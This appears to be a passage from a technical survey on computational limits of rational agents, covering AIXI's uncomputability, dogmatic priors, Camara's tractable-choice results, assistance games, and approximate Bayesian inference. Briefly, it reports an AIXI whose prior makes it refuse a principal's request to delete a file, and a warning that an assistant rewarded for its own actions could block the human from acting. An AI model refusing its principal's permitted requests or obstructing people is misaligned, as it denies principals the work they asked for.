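$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \left(r_t + \cdots + r_m\right)\, \xi(x_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}).$$

AIXI chooses actions with the same search through actions and observations that solves a POMDP with a fixed horizon, but it uses the universal mixture instead of a given model. In terms of exact expected-utility maximization, the environments are the situations the agent might be in, their rescaled weights are its credences, and total reward is its utility. If its lifetime is infinite, AIXI discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite.

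A principal's utility need not be a reward signal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize AIXI to utility functions over whole histories. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events matter less the later they happen. Without this condition there may be no optimal policy, as in the example of the assistant that could keep asking about the two files without penalty.

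Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that no computable policy is optimal under the universal mixture, whichever universal machine defines it. The proof is a diagonal argument. If a program computed AIXI's policy, there would be an environment that runs this program, gives reward 0 for as long as the agent does what the program would do, and gives reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment would be computable, so it would have some positive weight *w* in the mixture.

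In this environment the agent keeps following the program and receives no reward. AIXI's predictions of its own rewards become accurate, so its policy's expected value falls toward 0 and eventually below *w*. But the adversarial environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight in AIXI's beliefs is still at least *w*, and any deviation has an expected value of at least *w*. An optimal agent would therefore have deviated, contradicting the assumption that the program computes an optimal policy.

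AIXI is not one of the programs in its own mixture, so it is a poor model of an agent that shares its environment with equally capable agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a successor to AIXI that is part of its own environment. AIXI's ideal policy also takes no account of the agent's own computation, according to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026).

### Levels of uncomputability

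Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how uncomputable these ideals are. The hierarchy sorts uncomputable problems by the oracles a program would need to solve them. One example is a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given ordinary program halts.

| Level | Meaning for a quantity or a policy |
| --- | --- |
| Δ₁ | A program computes it, to any accuracy |
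| Σ₁ | A program approaches it from below |
| Δ₂ | A program's guesses converge to it (it is limit computable), or equivalently, a program with a halting oracle computes it |
| Δ₃ | The guesses of a program with a halting oracle converge to it |
| Δ₄ | The same as Δ₃, with an oracle for programs that have halting oracles |

Each level contains the one below it, so everything in Δ₂ is also in Δ₃. The next table shows the levels Leike and Hutter establish. The policies in it maximize discounted reward over an infinite lifetime.

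| Object | Exact | Within epsilon of the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solomonoff prior of a string | Σ₁ | – |
| Solomonoff prediction of the next bit | Δ₂ | – |
| The same prediction without programs that stop printing | Δ₃ | – |
| Optimal policy in a known, computable world | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI, revised definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

The third row is for a prior that leaves out programs that eventually stop producing output, because they make the probabilities add up to less than 1. No algorithm can determine which programs these are, and Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, the resulting predictions are not even limit computable.

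The two definitions of AIXI differ for similar reasons. Hutter's original definition for an infinite lifetime counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues without further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action. The revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the revised AIXI chooses the first. The revised AIXI is also easier to compute by one level of the arithmetical hierarchy, because computing it doesn't require determining which futures go on forever.

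Leike and Hutter (2018), in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical work. They conclude that AIXI is not limit computable but its epsilon-optimal version is.

### Why ties matter

Under the revised definition, a program can make guesses that converge to the value of each action. If one action is better than another, the guesses eventually put them in the right order and keep them there. But if both actions are worth exactly 0.5, the guesses for the first might run 0.6, 0.45, 0.525, 0.4875 and so on, while those for the second stay at 0.5. The first action then looks better at every odd guess and worse at every even one, so a program that always picks the current favorite keeps switching between the two. To apply a fixed rule such as "take the first action if they are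 equal", the program would have to establish that the two values are equal, which is harder than finding out which of two different values is larger.

Allowing a margin of error, epsilon, removes the problem. The program can keep its current choice until another action looks better by more than half of epsilon. Once its estimates are accurate enough, each further switch is a real improvement of at least some fixed size, so the program can switch only finitely many times. It ends up with an action within epsilon of the best, although it can't signal when it has done so. Leike and Hutter show that epsilon can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate.

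Leike and Hutter show that breaking ties can be hard by building an environment in which one action always earns the maximum and the other earns the same only if the answer to a certain hard question is yes. Their agent must take the second action whenever the two are tied. The exact standard allows either action in a tie, so an agent can meet it in this environment by always taking the first action, which requires no computation. Two other results do not depend on how the agent breaks ties: no computable policy is optimal under the universal mixture, and under the original definition, even epsilon-optimal policies are not limit computable on some universal machines.

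The epsilon-optimal version of the revised AIXI may still be uncomputable. In a POMDP with discounted reward, a program can come within any margin of the best value by looking far enough ahead, because it knows all the probabilities, but AIXI's probabilities aren't computable. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike gives an example with a universal machine that puts a lot of weight on one world. In this world, an observation encodes a program, and the agent then chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the encoded program halts, and otherwise the world ends. If the highest possible value is scaled to 1, the wrong choice loses at least 1/8, so an agent that always came within 1/9 of the optimum would solve the halting problem.

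Wyeth and Hutter looked for utility functions with better computability. Their results depend on how an agent interprets a hypothesis that stops making predictions. The agent can treat this as its death, which requires a utility for each history that ends there, or as ignorance about what follows, in which case it can assume the worst possible continuation. For nonnegative, continuous utilities that a program can approximate from below, assuming the worst lets a program also approximate the best achievable value from below. Under the death interpretation, this can fail if negative rewards are allowed. Neither result improves on limit computability for an epsilon-optimal policy.

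### AIXItl

Hutter also described AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain. The program with the most inflated estimate would otherwise be chosen, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their own expected reward under the universal mixture. For each decision, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

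The theorem about AIXItl is that no program within the limits on length, time and proof can justify a higher expected reward than AIXItl does. This guarantee is strong, but it leaves out good programs that have no short proof that they never overestimate their expected reward, and it does not make AIXItl optimal under the mixture's credences. Wyeth and Hutter note that whether AIXItl approaches AIXI as the limits grow depends on the strength of the proof system.

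AIXItl takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps for each decision, after an initial search through proofs that takes time exponential in their maximum length. With *l* set to 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, it may have to run some 10³⁰¹ programs before each action. Almost any useful program is far longer than that, so nobody could use AIXItl, though it does show that a bounded version of the ideal exists.

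### Learned approximations

A neural network trained to predict data from many sources also approximates a Bayesian mixture. Li and Teng ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee survives if the learned predictor loses at most η bits more than the mixture, in total and on average over data drawn from the mixture. Averaged over sources, the extra squared error is only of order η. For a single source μ, it can be as large as

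$$\eta \cdot 2^{K(\mu)}$$

up to a constant factor. With an η of a thousandth of a bit and a source that takes 30 bits to describe, this is about a million.

The worst case arises when a predictor concentrates its errors after a rare opening string. Suppose the string has probability *q* under the mixture. The predictor copies the mixture except in the *N* steps after the string, when it gives each bit a probability of 50%. Its average loss rises by at most *qN* bits, but in a deterministic world that always begins with this string, those steps contribute *N*/2 to its squared error.

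These bounds assume that η is finite over an infinite sequence, but no computable predictor satisfies this assumption for the universal mixture. If one did, Li and Teng's bound would make its total error finite on every computable sequence, which its adversarial sequence rules out. A learned predictor can therefore stay close to the universal mixture only up to some finite horizon.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, extends the analysis to agents, whose choices determine which predictions matter. If an agent relies on sequences of actions that were 100 times rarer in its training data, the worst-case penalty can grow by another factor of 100. A predictor can also be perfect on its training data while the agent that uses it chooses badly. In Suwandi's example, a safe action succeeds 50% of the time and an untried action would succeed 90% of the time,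 but the learned model predicts only a 10% chance of success for the untried action. If the training data contain only the safe action, the model has no measurable error, and the agent never tries the other action and so never discovers the mistake.

### The choice of universal machine

AIXI can have the same problem even without approximation, because its prior depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length. The choice seems harmless for prediction, since changing machines adds at most that program's length in bits to the total loss, but a short translation program is much less reassuring for an agent.

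In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that what they call a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy π, such as "never delete a file", as long as it expects enough reward from π. The prior comes from a universal machine with a very short program for an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. If this environment gets 99.9% of the credence, the ordinary mixture gets the rest, and total reward is at most 1, then any deviation from π has an expected value of at most 0.001. AIXI therefore follows π for as long as it expects more than 0.001 from doing so. Leike's thesis gives the details.

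Experience does not correct the belief. As long as the agent obeys, the threatening world and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so their relative weights never change. Only deviating could show the agent that the threat is false, and the agent expects almost no value from deviating.

The machine does not have to be extreme. It can run any program written for the ordinary machine with about ten extra bits. Its total prediction loss would therefore be at most about ten bits higher than the ordinary machine's, but an agent that uses it can be stuck with π forever. Another of Leike's machines, which needs *m* extra bits, makes every policy optimal for a lifetime of *m* steps.

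Two ways of choosing a natural universal machine fail to solve this problem. The first weights universal machines by the length of the programs that translate between them and looks for a stable set of weights, but Leike reports that no such set exists. The second requires a short translation program from some reference machine, which leaves open the choice of reference machine. The same problem affects the Legg-Hutter score, a well-known measure of intelligence that averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of this score. Leike shows that any computable policy scores close to the maximum for some choice of universal machine.

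Solomonoff's ideal is therefore not a single target that better and better machines could approach. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and finite resource limits so that the predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. The exact standard does not help to choose between universal machines, because whether a policy meets it depends on the agent's own credences. For example, an AIXI whose dogmatic prior leads it never to delete a file for its principal, even when asked, meets the standard perfectly.

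## Limits that come from the principal's utility

What a principal wants can make an agent's problem intractable even when the agent has simple, accurate beliefs and only one decision to make. Suppose an assistant must choose one of two suppliers for each kind of fruit it orders. Which suppliers deliver depends on which of four equally likely situations occurs.

| Fruit | First supplier delivers in | Second supplier delivers in |
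| --- | --- | --- |
| Apples | Situations 1 and 3 | Situation 4 |
| Bananas | Situations 1 and 2 | Situation 4 |
| Cherries | Situations 2 and 3 | No situation |

One principal gains 1 unit of utility for each kind of fruit that arrives. The assistant can then consider each fruit separately. The first supplier is always better, and ordering from all three first suppliers is worth 1.5 units.

Another principal can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil, and so gains 1 unit if anything arrives and nothing otherwise. Ordering from the first suppliers now has an expected utility of only 0.75, because nothing arrives in situation 4. The assistant should switch to the second supplier for bananas. This halves the chance of getting bananas, but something then arrives in every situation. The best supplier for each fruit now depends on the choices for the other fruits, and with 100 kinds of fruit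 there are about 10³⁰ possible orders.

The example can be written as a logical formula. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be true if the assistant uses the first supplier for apples, bananas and cherries, respectively. Something arrives in situation 1 exactly when "*a* or *b*" is true, and the other situations correspond to "*b* or *c*", "*a* or *c*" and "not *a* or not *b*". The expected utility of an order is therefore the share of these four clauses that it makes true. Any list of two-variable clauses can be encoded as a choice of suppliers this way, so an assistant that always ordered optimally could find the largest number of clauses that can be true together. This problem, MAX 2-SAT, has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

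In the bet on a Bayesian network, the agent had two options but could not compute the probability. Here it can read every probability from a short list, but it has too many combinations of actions to compare. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) also distinguishes hardness caused by a large set of actions from hardness caused by inference when the actions and utilities are fixed.

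### Camara's theorem

The example of the principal who can eat only one fruit comes from *Computationally Tractable Choice*, in which the economist Modibo Camara (2021) asked which utility functions a computationally limited agent can maximize. In Camara's model, an outcome is a list of numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ between 0 and 1, such as amounts of different goods or incomes from different assets. The agent chooses from menus of lotteries over these outcomes. Its choices are rational if they always maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function, and tractable if some program can make them in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description.

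The agent must be able to handle every menu with two options, which is enough to reveal its utility function. It must also be able to handle every product menu, where it chooses separately for each good and can combine the choices freely, as with the suppliers. Camara assumes that menus list payoffs and their probabilities plainly. Otherwise the result would be too easy to get, since a seller could describe an investment as one that is profitable if a hard puzzle has a solution.

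The first theorem concerns symmetric utility functions, which treat all the goods alike. If P differs from NP, an agent with such a utility function can be both rational and tractable only if the function is additively separable:

$$u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n)$$

An agent that maximizes such a function behaves as if it used narrow choice bracketing (making each choice without considering the others). Psychologists and economists have often observed this in people and treated it as a mistake. Conversely, if the utility function is additively separable and easy to compute, narrow bracketing finds the best option on every product menu in polynomial time.

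The theorem rules out tractable maximization for some very ordinary preferences. If a principal cares only about total income, an agent can tractably maximize expected utility only if utility is linear in that total. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time agent can always maximize expected utility for a principal who is at all risk-averse about total income.

Camara has to adapt the payoffs to the utility function to cover every symmetric function that is not separable. Without this change, if utility were the square of the total, a clause with both parts true would count for more than a clause with one part true, and the agent would no longer be maximizing the number of true clauses. Camara therefore splits each situation into three equally likely cases and sets the payoffs in each so that a true clause is worth 14/9, whether one or both of its parts are true, and a false clause is worth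 2/3.

Like the earlier hardness results, Camara's theorem has no consequences for any finite list of menus, since a program can memorize the best choice from each. One objection is that an agent might do well on nearly all the menus it meets. Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), replies with the example of an algorithm that takes a minute for 99% of problems and a year for the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and settle for something worse in the remaining 1%. Camara accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, but points out that the agent would not be rational in the standard sense, which, like exact expected-utility maximization, requires an optimal choice every time.

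### When only some goods interact

Many utility functions are neither symmetric nor fully separable. Suppose a principal must choose one of ten cities to live in and one of five quantities for each of 100 products. The value of each product, such as snow boots or gasoline, depends on the city but not on the other products. An assistant can find the best purchases for each city and then compare the cities, which takes 5,000 evaluations rather than the roughly 10⁷¹ needed to check every combination. Camara calls this approach dynamic choice bracketing.

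Camara proves that an agent with some precomputed advice can maximize expected utility on product menus in polynomial time if the Hadwiger number of a certain diagram grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of goods. The diagram has a point for each good and a line between any two goods that interact. Its Hadwiger number is the largest number of points that can remain after deleting points or merging connected ones until every remaining point is connected to every other. In the example with cities, this number stays the same however many products there are, so the condition holds.

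Camara also argued the converse, that maximization is intractable when the Hadwiger number grows faster, but the proof assumed a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3-SAT algorithm from Anthropic refutes that version too, since it needs no advice. A weaker result still holds when the Hadwiger number grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of goods. In that case, a tractable maximizer would provide compact 3-SAT solvers of the kind that Liberatore considers unlikely to exist. Whether maximization is tractable for growth rates in between is now an open question.

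The refutation matters less for actual machines. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm a day before Anthropic published its own. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

### Doing better by breaking the axioms

An agent that cannot maximize its principal's utility might maximize a simpler utility function instead. Its choices would still satisfy the expected-utility axioms, but Camara shows that they can serve the principal very badly.

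Suppose a principal's utility is the square root of the total income from 100 projects. The assistant chooses a "solo" or a "shared" option for each project, and there are 102 equally likely situations. Each project's solo option pays 1 in a single situation, which is different for each project. The shared options all pay 1 in the same two remaining situations.

An assistant that brackets narrowly picks the shared option every time because that option pays twice as often as a solo one. The principal receives 100 in two situations and nothing in the others, for an expected utility of 10 × 2/102, or 0.196. The best plan is to pick one shared option and 99 solo options. In 101 of the 102 situations this plan pays 1, so its expected utility is 0.990. The bracketing assistant gets 20% of the best plan's expected utility, and with 10,000 projects it would get 2%.

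A greedy assistant does much better. It goes through the projects in order, takes into account the choices it has already made, and assumes that the remaining projects will pay nothing. It picks the shared option for the first project. For the second, another shared payment would raise utility only from 1 to 1.41 in each of two situations, so the solo option is better. The solo option is also better for every later project, so the assistant arrives at the best plan.

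Camara proves that the greedy method, though not always optimal, achieves at least half of the best possible expected utility on every product menu if more of a good never hurts and returns diminish. But for many such utility functions, including the square root of the total, no rational and tractable agent can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum as the number of goods grows. This second theorem assumes that no compact 3-SAT solver exists. One step of its published proof cites the logarithmic bound that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the bound that still holds is enough to make the guaranteed share fall to zero.

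The proof generalizes the projects example. If an agent is rational and tractable, few goods can interact in the utility function its choices reveal. Such an agent therefore values a large group of goods separately, and one can build a menu like the one above from them.

The greedy assistant breaks the axiom of continuity because it gives absolute priority to earlier projects over later ones. An agent could run both the greedy method and a bracketing method on each menu and keep the better result. It would never do worse than the bracketing agent and would keep the guarantee of one half, but no single utility function would explain its choices. A principal with diminishing returns may therefore be better served by an assistant whose choices no utility function can explain. Camara concludes that economists need other definitions of rationality.

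### A principal whose goals are hidden

So far in this section, the assistant has known the principal's utility function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines a model, now usually called an assistance game, in which it does not. A human and a robot act in the same world, and both see its state and each other's actions. They receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and can learn about it from the human's actions.

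In one example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.53. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.06. The robot would infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 47.7. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a signal that the two values are close, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.06 on the first two items but gains 2.3 on the items the robot makes.

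The best policy for each player therefore depends on the other's, so the search has to cover pairs of policies. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduces this to a POMDP with a single imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees only what both players see, which excludes θ. At each step, it chooses the robot's action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of values of θ.

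The coordinator has far more actions than either player. With three actions for each player and ten possible values of θ, it has 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 actions. But a depth-first search can try them one at a time, so polynomial memory is still enough for a short horizon, as it is for a single agent in a POMDP.

### Two decision makers with separate information

The reduction works because the human's only private information is θ, which never changes. In a decentralized POMDP, two or more agents share a reward, but each keeps receiving observations that the others may not see. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether two such agents can achieve a given expected reward is NEXP-complete, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP, which includes all of EXP, is the class of yes-or-no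 questions where every "yes" has a proof of at most exponential length that a program can check in exponential time.

A single agent can choose its action after one history without considering what it would have done after another. Two agents with separate information can't, because the first agent's action has to suit every history the second may have seen, and the second agent's actions after those histories have to suit other histories of the first. All the choices are linked, so a search can't solve one branch and erase it from memory before starting the next.

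The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a tiling puzzle, in which one must decide whether given types of square tile can fill a large board so that neighboring tiles always match. A board of 1,024 by 1,024 has about a million squares, but 20 bits can specify any one of them. In the decision problem, each agent is told the position of one randomly chosen square, bit by bit, and then names a tile for it. The agents lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square or mismatched tiles for neighboring squares. Neither knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding a loss only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole board.

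The state can't record both squares, because there are about 10¹² possible pairs, so it stores one bit of each agent's square. After naming their tiles, the agents must repeat their squares bit by bit while the process checks whether the two squares are equal or adjacent. An agent that gives a false bit risks a penalty, since it doesn't know which bit the state has stored.

Complexity theorists have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no polynomial-time method solves this problem, whatever the answer to P versus NP. For a single agent with a short horizon, intractability is still a conjecture. The problem remains this hard even if the two agents' observations together would reveal the full state. It arises when a principal has two assistants that can't share everything they observe, or when a principal keeps learning things its assistant can't see.

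### An assistant in Minecraft

Even the easier problem of a single assistant with a known model of the human is far too large to solve exactly in a realistic setting. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft to test an approximate method. A human builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. The game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies, and more than 20,000 actions.

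Laidlaw and colleagues first fix a model of the human, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed on this POMDP. Most of its early block placements were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. They developed AssistanceZero, which separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. Its neural network predicts the human's next action and gives probabilities for the type of block at each location. A tree search uses these predictions to plan during training.

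This reduces a belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ goals to about 11,000 numbers, ten for each of 1,100 locations. The table shows the results on new houses, with a human model trained to imitate people.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Building actions by the human model | Share of the house built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
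| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best variant of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant could gain by preventing the human from acting.

With a more realistic human model, AssistanceZero cut the human's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert cut them only to 241. In a study with real people, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections, often removing similar misplaced blocks after a participant removed one or two.

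Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that assistance games are tractable in complex environments. They show that an approximate assistant can be useful, but they compare it with other assistants rather than with the optimum, which nobody can compute for this game. The human expert outperformed the approximate assistant, so there was room for improvement.

### Agreeing on many objectives

An assistance game assumes that the human and the robot start with the same prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops this assumption and asks how many messages agents must exchange to agree. There are *N* agents, including at least one human and one AI system, and *M* tasks. Each task has up to *D* possible states and an objective that gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The agents agree on a task when, with probability above 1 − δ, their expected values for its objective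 differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents can agree on all the tasks after a number of messages of order

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

For one human, one AI system and one task, this is *D* + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000, but if the state consists of 50 yes-or-no facts, *D* is about 10¹⁵. The number of messages can thus be about as large as if one agent sent the other its probability for every state.

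The differing priors cause this dependence on *D*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two agents with a common prior need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, or 1,000 in the same example, however many states there are.

This formula is an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out a faster method. Nayebi's lower bound implies that if the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large, no protocol can avoid the resulting overhead, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. The objectives may be unrelated, and then agreeing on one doesn't help with the next.

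Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power that exchange noisy messages. They can still agree with high probability, but the time required now grows exponentially with the number of states, tasks and agents.

The exact standard doesn't require any such agreement, but under Demski's alternative the agent would have to learn the human's probabilities. Nayebi's bounds suggest this could take a great deal of communication if the two start with different priors and the agent has only messages to learn from.

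## Whether approximation rescues the standard

Some agents that fail the exact standard lose almost no reward. In the formula game with ten variables, an agent that always declines falls short of the best policy by less than 10⁻³⁶ units of reward. A natural reply to the theorems is that an agent should only have to come close to the maximum. Whether this weaker standard is feasible depends on what the agent has to approximate and what kind of world it is in.

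### Four kinds of closeness

Approximation can mean any of four things here, none of which guarantees the others. An agent's estimate of a probability can be within a fixed margin of the correct value, such as 0.01, or within a fixed factor of it, such as 2. Its policy can have nearly the highest expected utility, or it can take the same action as the best policy most of the time.

Suppose an assistant is considering whether to delete a file that looks useless. Exact computation would give a 0.1% chance that its principal needs the file. Deleting a useless file gains 1 unit of utility and deleting a needed one loses 10,000, so deleting has an expected utility of about −9, while keeping the file is worth 0. If the assistant instead estimates the chance at 0.001%, its estimate is well within 0.01 of the correct probability, but deleting appears to be worth about +0.9. An estimate within a factor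 of 2 of the correct probability would have led it to keep the file.

An estimate that is accurate to within a small factor can also mislead. The probability that the file is useless is 99.9%, and an estimate of 99.999% is within a factor of 1.001 of that. But this estimate puts the chance that the principal needs the file at 0.001% instead of 0.1%, which is the same hundredfold error.

A policy can also be close to the best one in its actions but not in its value, or the reverse. In the problem with two files and an unreliable principal, the best policy is to ask until one file leads by three and then delete it, which is worth 5.2. A policy that asks in the same way but then deletes the other file takes the same action as the best policy about four times out of five, yet it is worth −103.6. If the assistant could ask by email or by chat, with the same cost and reliability, a policy that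 always used chat would be worth exactly as much as one that always used email, though the two would share only their last action.

Even "nearly the highest expected utility" is ambiguous. In the file problem, a policy with an expected utility of 0 gets none of the 5.2 units available. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome changes no preference, but the same policy then gets 95% of the maximum. A guarantee of some fraction of the maximum, such as the at least half that Camara's greedy assistant gets, is therefore meaningful only if utility has a natural zero. Requiring a policy to come within a fixed margin of the maximum avoids this problem, but how strict that is depends on the range of utilities. A margin of 1 unit is strict if outcomes differ by thousands of units, but every policy meets it if they differ by less than 1.

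### Estimating probabilities by sampling

An agent can estimate a probability in a Bayesian network by drawing values for the variables at random, parents before children. Each pass produces one complete possible world, and the share of worlds in which a claim is true is an estimate of its probability. By a standard bound due to Wassily Hoeffding, the estimate is within ε of the correct value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

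$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

About 18,400 samples are enough for a margin of error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, and about 72,500 reduce the chance of a larger error from 5% to one in a million. The required number of samples doesn't depend on the number of variables, so a network of 50 million variables needs no more samples than a network of 50, although each sample takes longer to generate.

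This makes the even-money bet on a logical formula easy. Choosing correctly every time is PP-hard, but an agent that estimates the probability to within 0.01 can choose wrongly only when the probability is within 0.01 of 1/2, and that mistake costs at most 0.02 units. The agent may not even need random numbers. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* shows that a deterministic algorithm can achieve the same margin in polynomial time if no variable has more than a fixed number of parents.

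The number of samples needed grows with the square of 1/ε, so a margin ε of one in a million requires about 1.8 trillion samples. If the margin is smaller than 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ for a formula with *n* variables, the agent could round its estimate to the nearest possible value and recover the exact count, so the problem is as hard as exact counting.

Rare events cause a similar difficulty for an agent that must estimate probabilities to within a given factor. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) uses a bound on the number of samples that is inversely proportional to the probability being estimated. Under this bound, the agent needs about 1.5 billion samples to estimate a one-in-a-million chance to within 10% with 95% confidence. It doesn't know this number in advance, because the number depends on the probability it is trying to find. No finite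 number of samples is enough if the probability is zero, and determining whether it is zero is NP-hard.

Conditioning on evidence creates a worse problem, because the simplest method, rejection sampling, discards every generated world that contradicts the observations. If the agent has made 20 independent observations, each of which had even odds, only about one world in a million (2²⁰) matches them all. To keep 18,400 worlds, the agent has to generate about 19 billion, and each further observation of this kind doubles that number.

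### Why conditioning makes approximation hard

Better methods than rejection sampling exist, but Dagum and Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* that none works efficiently on every network unless P equals NP. They showed that even very crude estimates of conditional probabilities would be enough to solve 3-SAT.

It uses a network like Cooper's, in which *n* fair coins set the variables of a formula and an output node is true if they satisfy it. Conditioning on a true output leaves only the satisfying assignments, all equally likely. Suppose some method can estimate any conditional probability to within 0.49. It can then estimate, to within 0.49, the probability that *x*₁ is true given that the output is true.

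If the estimate is above 1/2, the correct probability must be above 0, so at least one satisfying assignment makes *x*₁ true. If the estimate is 1/2 or less, the correct probability must be below 1, so at least one satisfying assignment makes *x*₁ false. One then substitutes that value into the formula, builds the network for the shorter formula and does the same for *x*₂. After *n* estimates, every variable has a value. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, this procedure has found one, so if the final assignment fails, the formula has none. Ravanbakhsh (2019), in *Probabilistic Graphical Models*, sketches the argument in this form.

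Guaranteeing anything better than always answering "1/2" is therefore NP-hard, even with a single observation and at most three parents per variable. Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem because, as Huggins explains, a fast randomized method that was right with high probability would put all of NP inside RP, which few complexity theorists expect.

Estimating a probability to within any constant factor is NP-hard, even when there is no evidence to condition on. Such an estimate is zero exactly when the correct probability is zero, and Cooper's proof shows that recognizing a zero probability is NP-hard.

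Approximation still makes inference somewhat easier. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* considers a machine that can call on an imaginary device for solving NP problems. This machine can efficiently count satisfying assignments to within a factor, with a small chance of error, but exact counting is probably still too hard for it. Several other ways of relaxing the problem do not make it easier.

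### Noisy evidence

The hardness proof depends on the evidence being perfectly reliable. Suppose the agent instead observes the output through a sensor that reports "true" with probability 60% when the output is true and 40% when it is false. If the formula has 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment, one report of "true" raises the odds of that assignment from about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 1.5 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The probability that *x*₁ is true stays at almost exactly 1/2, so 1/2 is now an excellent estimate.

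*An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) turns this kind of observation into an efficient algorithm for networks without extreme probabilities. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability across the rows of that variable's table. The largest ratio of highest to lowest in the network is its local variance bound, *B*, which is 1.5 for the sensor. The probabilities may be small, as long as they don't vary much from row to row. If *B* and the number of observations are both bounded, the algorithm estimates conditional probabilities to within any fixed factor in polynomial time.

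Weighting samples instead of discarding them shows why the ratio matters. The agent sets each observed variable to its observed value, draws the others at random, and weights the resulting world by the probability of the observations in that world. With *k* observations, no world can have more than *Bᵏ* times the weight of another, so the number of samples required grows at most in proportion to *Bᵏ*. For 20 reports from sensors like the one above, *Bᵏ* is about 3,300. If the sensors are 90% reliable, *B* is 9 and *Bᵏ* is about 10¹⁹, so more reliable sensors weaken the guarantee.

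The guarantee depends on the limit on the number of observations. Each report of "true" multiplies the odds of the satisfying assignment by 1.5, so 171 independent reports bring it from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to about even odds. Many weak clues can therefore encode a hard puzzle as well as one perfect observation can. Kwisthout's survey reports that approximation within any margin below 1/2 is NP-hard for every *B* above 1 if the number of observations is unlimited. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant that works for years and accumulates thousands of small clues about its principal.

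| What the agent wants to estimate | Within a fixed margin below 1/2 | Within a fixed factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A probability without evidence | Polynomial time, by sampling | NP-hard |
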